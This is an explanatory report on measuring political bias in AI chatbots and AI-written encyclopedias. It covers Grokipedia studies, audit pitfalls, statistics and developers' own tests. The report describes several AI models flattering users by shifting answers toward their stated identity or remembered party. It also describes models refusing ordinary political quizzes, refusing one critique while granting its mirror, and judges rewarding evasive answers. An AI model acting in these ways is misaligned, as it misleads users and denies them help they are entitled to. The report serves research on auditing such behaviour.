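Encyclopedias are convenient to audit because two of them often cover the same subject. xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with 885,279 entries, and Elon Musk, xAI's founder, presented it as a correction to Wikipedia's bias. Its slant can reach people who never visit the site. Koch and Posztos (2026) report in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. The debate experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues suggests that models can also learn from its text.

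*What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of Grokipedia's articles were basically derived from Wikipedia, the encyclopedia it is meant to correct. An average across the whole site can therefore hide large differences from Wikipedia in the articles that Grok rewrote.

In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) paired 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with Grokipedia's versions and measured how similar the texts were. In 34% of the pairs, the texts closely matched. In the rest, Grokipedia's articles were longer and harder to read than Wikipedia's, and had about 21 references per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 35.

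Rewriting an article often changes its tone more than its account of events. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that both encyclopedias connected people and events in much the same way. Grokipedia's language was more moralising and put more emphasis on conflict.

#### Biographies of politicians

Two larger studies looked at how the encyclopedias portray politicians. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used four judge models to rate 1,394 pairs of articles on members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. In both encyclopedias, the bias favoured the politician more often than it went against them.

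Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favourable to the second group. On a scale from −2 (strongly biased against) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), the rating of Grokipedia's articles rose by 0.22 for each standard deviation that a party was further to the economic right. This tendency was consistent but small, and few readers would notice it in a single article.

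All four judges, including Grok, the model that writes Grokipedia, rated Grokipedia the more biased of the two encyclopedias. But their ratings differed widely on how much bias there was, with Claude rating 15% of Grokipedia's articles neutral and DeepSeek 84%. An auditor who used one judge could trust the ranking of the two encyclopedias but not the percentage of biased articles. The researchers have not yet compared the ratings with those of human readers.

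Koch and Posztos used a classifier to estimate, sentence by sentence, whether the writer of an American politician's biography supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography seemed more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans. For Democrats, the figure was 53% and the average shift was close to zero.

That average hides a pattern. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the researchers compared the shift in November with an ideology score that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The best-fitting line was:

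shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A Republican at +0.5 moves right by about 0.18. A Democrat at −0.3 hardly moves, and one at −0.6 moves left by about 0.07. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. The formula also includes a general shift to the right, since a politician with a score of zero would move right by 0.067. But zero on a scale of voting records isn't necessarily the point at which a biography should sound neutral.

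The researchers also looked for favouritism by the owner. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it had spent nothing. The shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second, a difference well within the margin of error.

One of their examples shows how wording can add slant and how hard slant is to measure. Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions. Grokipedia's sentence about the same event begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier gave a probability of almost 0 that the author of Wikipedia's sentence supports conservatives, and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. But the added words describe DeWine's position, and a critic of his could have written them. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't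 separate describing a view from endorsing it. Some of the stretching may therefore occur only because Grokipedia includes more about what politicians believe.

This could also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about the left. The most liberal Americans' biographies sounded more liberal on Grokipedia, while the four judges found the site harsher on socially liberal politicians worldwide. A text can dwell on someone's liberal views and still portray that person unfavourably. Asking the four judges to rate the American biographies would test this.

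### Whose sources count as reliable

An encyclopedia can also acquire a slant through its sources. Mohammadi and Yasseri scored the political leaning of each cited news outlet and averaged the scores for each article. An earlier draft, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), gives the averages for the articles that differed most. On a scale from −100 (left) to +100 (right), Wikipedia's news sources averaged about −31 and Grokipedia's about −25, so Grokipedia's sources were further right but still mostly left-leaning. In the published study, the rightward shift was largest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art, though many individual articles shifted left.

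Because this measure relies on outlet labels, it gives an article that quotes a conservative newspaper to rebut it the same score as one that adopts the newspaper's view. It also leaves out academic and government sources, which Grokipedia uses more than Wikipedia does, according to *What did Elon change?*. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (2026) examined the text itself, though for only six pairs of articles, and reached a similar conclusion. It found that both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framing and that Grokipedia gave more prominence to right-leaning content.

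*What did Elon change?* also reports that Grokipedia cites a smaller share of reliable sources. Part of that measurement depends on categories drawn up by Wikipedia's editors, whose judgement some critics reject. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes the complaint of Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger, who argues that partisan bias leads editors to accept CNN and the *Washington Post* but avoid right-wing outlets such as *The Federalist*. Sanger wants them to abolish what he calls "source blacklists".

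The complaint is a partly fair objection to a reliability score that relies on those editors, but a weaker defence of particular sources that Grokipedia uses. DiResta reports that the site cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. Those counts are tiny for so large an encyclopedia, so they are better evidence of poor screening than of a general slant.

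In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia*, Yasseri agrees with Musk that Wikipedia is biased, because people who volunteer for such projects tend to share values and often political leanings. Musk also predicted that his own site, Grokipedia, would surpass Wikipedia "in breadth, depth and accuracy", as Tuquero (2025) quotes him in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, disputes the claim of accuracy but credits the AI with finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

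Which of the two encyclopedias is closer to neutral depends on the standard used. If the standard for news sources is zero, Grokipedia's −25 is better than the other encyclopedia's −31. But Grokipedia did worse by the definition of neutrality that the four judge models applied to politicians' biographies.

Readers who find a slanted sentence on Wikipedia can edit it or argue about it in public. On Grokipedia they can only suggest changes, and Masnick and Moody, in *grokipedia*, a series of Techdirt posts, quote a *Lawfare* investigation which found that Grokipedia had stopped processing suggestions in April 2026. The investigators' request to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public stayed "in review". An apparent partial rewrite of Grokipedia in March also did not reduce the slant that Koch and Posztos had measured in February. When they checked the same Republicans' biographies again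 in November, the average shift to the right was 0.125, compared with 0.126 before.

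## Ruling out false results

An audit can report a political bias that a model doesn't have, or miss one that it does have. The error can come from who seems to be asking, the wording of the requests, the version of the product, the judge model or the statistics. An auditor can expose most of these errors by repeating part of the test with one thing changed.

### When the model adapts to the auditor

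Sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answer to what it infers the user believes, can distort an audit because the auditor is also a user. Törnberg and Schimmel measured this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. In April 2026, they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three sets of questions:

- the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test
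- 25 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types
- 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, for which the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered

When the researchers gave no information about who was asking, all six models leaned left on all three sets. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, adding a sentence about the asker. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same. The experiment produced 30,990 responses, with these results for the 500 survey questions:

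| Stated asker | Questions on which models answered more like Democrats than Republicans |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher who audits AI | Within 5 points of the result for no stated asker |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's voters, the shift to the right for a conservative was eight times as large as the shift to the left for a progressive. In the percentages above, the ratio is closer to three. By either measure, models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move further left.

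Törnberg and Schimmel suggest a second reason, that models treat the usual audit question as coming from someone who wants a left-wing answer. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When no asker was specified, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When asked to describe the unspecified asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of descriptions, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

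This evidence is suggestive, but a model might name the answer it would have given anyway. The models also rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. When the asker was a retiree or an "ordinary American", the answers moved right by less than a tenth as much as they did for a conservative Republican. Most of the left lean therefore remains for users who don't reveal their politics. Because models adjust their answers to the asker, a default score doesn't describe how they answer everyone, but this sycophancy doesn't explain away the default lean.

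The sentence about the asker could also work as an instruction to write a conservative answer. But the answers also moved right, though less far, when the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That version contains no request for anything "as a conservative", so following an instruction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

An auditor can check for this problem by sending a sample of her requests without saying who is asking, then resending it with the asker described as left-wing, right-wing and nonpartisan in turn. She should report all four scores. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so the shifts could be larger or smaller when a model writes articles.

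### Stated identity and stated opinion

Users can reveal their politics by stating their identity or their opinions. An MIT study of the 2024 US election found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" and "I am Hispanic" swayed models' answers, according to Fortune (2025). *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) later separated the two kinds of information.

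They wrote 450 policy dilemmas with a model's help and turned each into a short news item containing evidence for both sides. Thirteen models then wrote opinions of up to 200 words on these items under four conditions: with a description of the user's political group, with an opinionated argument that gave no hint of the user's identity, with both, and with neither. Three judge models scored the results from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

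All 13 models shifted towards the views they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The table shows the difference between each model's average shift for right-wing users and its average shift for left-wing users. A negative number means the model moved away from the user's side.

| Model | Group description only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
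| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 models, the models most affected by a user's identity tended to be the least affected by the user's opinion (correlation −0.76). An auditor who tested only stated opinions would have rated Kimi as resistant to sycophancy. An auditor therefore needs to test identity and opinion separately, and also together, because the combined shift was well below the sum of the two separate shifts.

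Identity had a less visible effect on the text. The judges flagged 9% of answers for leaving out one side's facts when users revealed nothing about themselves, 20% when users described their group and 28% when they stated an opinion. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings on 100 answers to users who had revealed both their group and their opinion.

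### What ChatGPT remembers about its users

Most users don't state their party before asking a question, but a chatbot can infer it. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with different political views who never stated their ideology, and ChatGPT and Grok adapted to them during a conversation. An audit that sends every request in a new conversation would miss this adaptation, along with anything the chatbot's memory carries over from earlier conversations.

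The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit that used real people's accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions about candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. The extension sent each question four times from each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

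Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were given the four answers in random order, without labels showing the memory setting. The repeated questions let the researchers subtract random variation between answers. For example, if answers with and without memory differed by 0.9 points on average, and two answers with the same setting differed by 0.8, memory would account for 0.1 points.

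The measured effect was about that size, at 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points). On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations (about 0.08 points) towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, also reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

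An average shift of 0.08 points is tiny, but it could come from a few large shifts. If one answer in 36 moved by three points and the rest stayed the same, the average would also be 0.08. In one case from the study, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race, and the answer was rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on. An auditor should therefore publish the spread of the shifts as well as the average.

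The Algorithms+Elections Project calls these results preliminary, and the evidence that answers moved towards the user's party is only moderately strong (p < 0.05). The comparison may understate the full effect of personalisation, because the model can often still see a user's name and rough location when memory is off. It also can't show whether ChatGPT leans left or right overall, because it compares each user's answers only with one another.

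An auditor without 160 volunteers can create several accounts and use some for left-wing conversations and others for right-wing ones. She then sends the same neutral request several times from each account and from a fresh one. If the responses differ no more between accounts than within an account, she has found no evidence of personalisation.

### Wording, answer order and language

A model can also respond to a question's form and ignore its content. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues averaged each model's Political Compass scores over 300 versions of the test that differed in wording, language and option order. A model that always picks the first option may look extreme in one version, but its average over all orders falls at the centre of the chart, as does the average of a model that answers at random. A score near the centre can therefore mean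 that the model has moderate views or that it barely responded to the statements. To tell these apart, the auditor can reverse the order of the options and check whether the model still gives the same answer to each statement.

Some models reject almost every proposal, which can look like political bias. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three. It rejected 91% of the proposals for which yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those for which yes was the conservative vote. An audit with only progressive proposals would have found a right-wing bias, and one with only conservative proposals would have found a left-wing bias. Including both kinds shows that the model tends to vote no regardless of which side a proposal favors.

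By Törnberg and Schimmel's count, the Political Compass Test has 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones, so a model that tends to agree with statements will score further right than its views justify. That tendency can't explain the left-wing scores that most models get.

Barmettler also asked the referendum questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Consistency across the languages ranged from 50% for Mistral Large to 98% for GPT-5.4. Inconsistency isn't necessarily political bias, because answers may change in both directions between languages. An auditor should still report each language separately and have native speakers check that no translation makes a proposal sound more attractive.

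A model's answer to one question can also depend on the other questions in the prompt. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticises an early study for putting dozens of questions into one prompt, since this can produce different answers from asking each in a new conversation. Asking a sample of the questions both ways shows whether the answers differ.

### Web search, silent updates and the product people use

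A model's training ends before most of the events that voters ask about. In *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), the models had to get current information about the 2026 Senate races from web pages they searched for and chose. A slanted answer could therefore come from the model, the pages, or the model's choice of pages. An auditor can repeat the requests with search off and save every page the model cites with search on. If the slant appears only with search on, she should examine the saved pages first.

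The model can change during an audit. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that many updates are unannounced, so two tests of a model with the same name may be tests of different systems. In the Swedish election study, Bruinsma and colleagues recorded the date of every request and the exact model identifier returned, because a developer can give a new version the same short name. To detect an update, an auditor can send a small fixed set of requests every day and look for a sudden change in the scores. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a large version of this check, in which researchers sent over 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily for four months before the 2024 election.

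Auditors often use the developer interface, which lets a program send requests directly to a model, without the public chatbot's hidden instructions, tools and filters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the developer interface and the public chatbot to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They switched memory off. They also sent the two copies of each prompt within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to explain any difference.

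Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface, and answers were more consistent. Adding leaked or published versions of the hidden instructions to the developer requests did not reliably close the gap. The researchers could not confirm that both routes used the same model version. None of their nine tests measured political slant, so the study gives no estimate of how much a political score would change, but it does show that an auditor can't assume the two routes are equivalent.

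An auditor who uses a developer interface can check her results by repeating a sample of her requests on the chatbot's website. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports on a nonprofit's test before the midterms in which a third of Claude's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website.

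### When the judge model is biased

A judge model's errors become part of the audit's result, and scoring more texts doesn't remove them. Suppose a model writes 50 articles for rent control, 50 against it and 100 balanced ones, so its true stance score is 0. The judge labels 30 of the balanced articles as supportive and all the others correctly. The judge is right 85% of the time, but the score becomes (80 − 50) / 200 = +0.15. That exceeds the margin of error of about 0.11, so the auditor would report a bias that came entirely from the judge.

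A judge can also hide a bias. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three models labelled tweets about abortion. Humans labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9% that way, and the other two models 43.9%. The models labelled many of the remaining tweets neutral. The test covered only one issue, but a judge with this fault would make a one-sided model look balanced.

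Comparing judges from different companies exposes errors they don't share. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown different political leanings in its own tests. As a check, the judges scored three texts on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The average scores were 50.1 for a left-wing text, −62.3 for a right-wing text and 15.5 for a balanced one. The judges agreed closely, but they placed the balanced text left of centre. Either the text leaned slightly left or the judges shared a bias, and adding more judges of the same kind could not show which.

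Human labels can reveal the judge's errors. The labellers should include supporters of both sides, and should not know which model wrote each text or how the judge labelled it. The auditor then calculates the judge's error rate separately for texts that are in favour, against and balanced. With 100 texts of each kind, a measured error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. In the rent control example, this check would show that the judge made all its errors on balanced articles and always in the same direction.

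Abboud and colleagues used several checks in their study of country bias. They rescored every pair of answers with a judge from another company, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. They also hid the countries' names from the judge, which changed the scores only slightly. An auditor of party bias can do the same with politicians' names. If hiding them changes the scores a lot, the names were influencing the judge's scores.

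Trhlik and Stenetorp paired machine-written articles with human ones, but this cancels only the errors that a judge makes equally on both. In audits of published text, AI-text detectors and classifiers that have learned to recognise outlets can introduce further errors.

### More texts or more issues

If an auditor collects 200 articles on each of ten issues, the 2,000 articles are not independent pieces of evidence about a model's politics. If the model tends to favor rent control, most of its 200 articles on rent control will favor it, and the two-hundredth will add almost no evidence about how the model treats immigration or taxes.

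To estimate the margin of error of the average score, let *k* be the number of issues and *n* the number of texts on each. *B* is the standard deviation of the model's true leans across issues, and *W* is the standard deviation of the texts on a single issue:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(B²/k + W²/(k × n))

More texts reduce only the second term, while more issues reduce both. Suppose the auditor scores every text −1, 0 or +1, with +1 for the left-wing side, and that *B* is 0.5 and *W* is 0.8:

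| Issues | Texts per issue | Total texts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | ±0.31 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | ±0.31 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | ±0.14 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | ±0.10 |

Collecting ten times as many texts on the same ten issues would barely reduce the margin of error. If the auditor treated the original 2,000 texts as independent, she would report a margin of ±0.04 and could mistake a chance result for a clear political bias. An implausibly small margin from an audit with few issues is a sign of this error. If she makes a claim only about those ten issues, variation between issues no longer adds to the margin, so the narrower claim can be precise.

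The same reasoning applies to claims about models in general. Törnberg and Schimmel had thousands of answers but only six models, so their main test treated each model as a single piece of evidence. All six shifted further right for the conservative than left for the progressive. If each model were equally likely to shift further either way, all six would shift further in the same direction in 2 of 64 cases, about 3% of the time.

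### Testing many issues at once

Auditors usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability that an unbiased model would produce a result at least as extreme as the one measured. An auditor who tests 107 issues, as many as the Swedish study covered, should expect about five significant results (107 × 0.05 = 5.35) even if the model has no bias on any of them. If she publishes those five and leaves out the other 102, the model will look biased.

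One remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Wang and colleagues applied to 63 comparisons and Barmettler to 30. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one its own limit. With 107 issues, the limit for the smallest is 0.05 × 1/107, for the second 0.05 × 2/107, and so on. She finds the last p-value in the list that is below its limit, then keeps that result and all those before it. Suppose 12 of the 107 issues have p-values below 0.05, and these are the first five:

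| Position | p-value | Limit | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | Yes, because the fourth is below its limit |
| 4 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 0.0023 | No |

If the other seven are also above their limits, four of the 12 findings remain. The method is designed to keep false findings to an average of 5% of those it accepts. A correction can change an audit's conclusion. In the Swedish study, no difference in a model's distance from the parties stayed significant after correction.

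A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove neutrality. A stance score of +0.05 with a margin of error of 0.11 is compatible with no lean and with a lean of +0.16. To support a claim that a model is neutral, an auditor should decide beforehand how large a lean would matter, then collect enough evidence to rule out a lean of that size.

### A checklist for judging an audit

Few audits meet every point below. The first three matter most, because good statistics can't rescue an audit that tested the wrong thing.

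1. **Standard:** Did the auditors say what an unbiased result would look like, and did they choose this standard before they saw the results?
2. **System:** Do they name the product or developer interface, model version, dates, language, and memory and search settings? Do their conclusions stay within those conditions?
3. **Requests:** Do the requests resemble what people really ask for? Do they come in many wordings and include proposals from both political sides?
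4. **Asker:** Did the auditors check whether the result changes with the user's stated identity, stated opinion or earlier conversations?
5. **Repetition:** Did they send requests more than once, each time in a new conversation, and compare the bias with the ordinary variation between answers?
6. **Missing answers:** Do they report refusals and blank answers separately for each side?
7. **Scoring:** Did people label a sample without seeing the judge's labels, and do the auditors give its error rates for each side? Did a judge from another company produce similar results?
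8. **Published text:** If the audit covers published articles, did the auditors measure the detector's errors for each side and test their classifier on unfamiliar outlets?
9. **Margin of error:** Does the margin take into account that texts on the same issue resemble one another?
10. **Number of tests:** How many comparisons did the auditors make, including those they left out of the summary, and did they correct for that number?
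11. **Size:** Is the bias large enough to matter? If the auditors found none, could their test have detected one that would?
12. **Openness:** Did they publish the requests, answers, scoring instructions and labels, and disclose who paid for the work?

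## What developers test, correct and must report

Developers are better placed than outside auditors to find out why a model leans politically, because they have the training data, the ratings that shaped the model's answers and the versions saved during training. They also write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's model receives before each conversation.

By running one test on every saved version, a developer can locate the stage at which a lean appears. These invented stance scores run from −1 (every text against rent control) to +1 (every text in favour):

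| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | +0.05 |
| After training on sample answers | +0.08 |
| After training on ratings | +0.30 |
| With the chatbot's system prompt | +0.15 |

Most of this lean came from training on ratings, so the developer should start by checking how raters scored answers about rent control. The system prompt halved the lean for people who use the chatbot, but customers who send requests through the developer interface without that prompt still get a lean of +0.30. Base models don't follow instructions, so for a fair comparison the developer would have to give every version the opening of an article to continue.

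### Where a bias can begin

**Training text.** Brookings traces part of models' usual left lean to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, but does not give the share of each. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Elbouanani and colleagues changed how a model responded to left- and right-wing arguments by training it on Grokipedia's articles instead of Wikipedia's.

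*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* cites work by Rozado in which a small amount of further training on sample answers shifted models to arbitrary points on the political spectrum. Gab's conservative chatbot Arya is a commercial example. When Brookings asked it each quiz question three times, its answers differed on 42.5% of the questions, and it garbled options into forms such as "agreeStrongly". The political training could have caused these problems, or the model could simply be weak.

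Potter and colleagues found that 18 models preferred Biden to Trump, more strongly after instruction training. Fulay and colleagues found a left lean in most of the reward models they had trained only to prefer true statements. Neither result shows that raters' politics were the cause, though Tam (2026) lists this as one possibility in *The Amplifying Mirror*. Repeated preference training can also strengthen a trait the model already has.

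Some rewards reflect a deliberate political choice. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views. A third is to avoid writing rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. This third trait is in some tension with the company's aim that Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints on request.

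Developers can change a model's political answers after release. In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. According to Brookings, a new version the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Brookings thinks further training was the most likely cause of Grok's political changes, but a new system prompt can also change answers overnight, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which of the two was responsible.

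Truth Search scored as liberal in the Brookings test even though it cited only conservative outlets, and just a handful of them. Many of the cited articles had little to do with the questions, so the model probably answered mostly from its training. Developers can't be sure of controlling a chatbot's slant by choosing its sources.

### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five questions are neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded", while the neutral one mentions security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

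A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The overall score runs from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the company reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to guide the scoring, and even these scored above 0.

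The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. They showed more bias in response to charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones, but the score doesn't show whether that bias leans left or right. A chatbot that flattered angry liberals and angry conservatives equally would score badly without favouring either party. The test therefore measures sycophancy along with political bias, and a low score can't be compared with a left–right score from another audit.

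OpenAI also applied its scoring to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes, homework help and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. Still, only OpenAI could have made this estimate, because no outsider has a representative sample of its users' conversations.

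OpenAI's test left out web search and mainly covered American English. OpenAI published a few sample questions and a shortened version of the judge's instructions, but Brookings objects that this isn't enough for anyone to reproduce the test.

### Anthropic's test of Claude

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test built on 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts, one pair for each combination of 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, analysis, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers on three measures: even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals. Even-handedness means that both requests in a pair got help of similar depth and quality. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail.

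Anthropic ran the test on its own models and four competitors:

| Model | Tested with a system prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

The second column matters because Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness. Claude ran with a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed and GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, so the gap of five or six points between them may partly reflect the set-up. Llama 4's score is too low for the set-up to be a likely explanation.

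Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more often than any other model. A higher figure isn't always better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments. The model could also have a bias that the average doesn't show, if it added most of its caveats to one side's essays.

Anthropic still uses this test. Its September 2026 system card reports 98.3% even-handedness for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came mainly from humorous stories that argue a position and from requests to convince the user of something. Testing without the system prompt is good practice because it shows what business customers get if they don't add their own instructions.

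If the score is a simple pass rate, about 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed. The card's discussion of political bias doesn't include which side got the weaker answer in those pairs. A near-even split would be noise, but if all 23 went against the same side, that would be a small, consistent bias.

A newer result is less well documented. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported a 99% even-handedness score for its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site also ran its own test of 36 mirrored prompt pairs, and an outside judge model passed two of the Claude models on 34 to 36 of them. A test this small can't confirm the 99% score, because a model that failed 8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 36 pairs.

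### How far to trust a developer's own test

A developer that tests its own model chooses the standard, the prompts and usually the judge. The choice of standard can determine whether the result is reassuring or alarming. The consistency-training study compared answers to matched requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. Its judge looked for 38 techniques that can slant a text without stating an opinion, including selective facts, loaded words and stricter demands for proof from one side.

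In one example, GPT-5.5 listed ten harms when asked to criticize Christianity. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

The researchers called the resulting score sentiment consistency. They also ran Anthropic's published test on several of the same models:

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|
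| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

Both tests rank the four models in the same order, which is some evidence that they measure related things. But their percentages aren't on the same scale, because the second test also deducts marks for slight differences in tone. A company could truthfully report 90% from one test or 38% from the other, and readers who saw only one score couldn't tell how strict the test was.

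The choice of prompts also affects the refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, but Brookings reports that it repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes, even after several reminders. Both results can be right because most of Anthropic's prompts are requests for help with a task, while the quizzes are about the model's own opinion.

When Anthropic checked its judge against other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while people in a similar exercise agreed in 85%. Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than the human raters. But two judges that each pass about 90% of pairs would agree on 82% by chance, so the 92% figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears.

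The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A judge with that weakness would reward models for politely evading requests.

Despite these weaknesses, developers can test thousands of prompts on versions that nobody else has, and they can fix problems before release. They can also invite critics to give feedback. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, but these sessions don't replace letting those groups choose some of the test questions.

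Publishing the test is the most useful safeguard. Anthropic released its prompts and its judge's instructions, so Brookings' complaint about secrecy applies much more to OpenAI. Grok 4.3 scored 53% in the outside rerun, whereas the earlier Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's test. The difference may be due to changes in the model or to different settings, and other researchers can now investigate it without asking either company.

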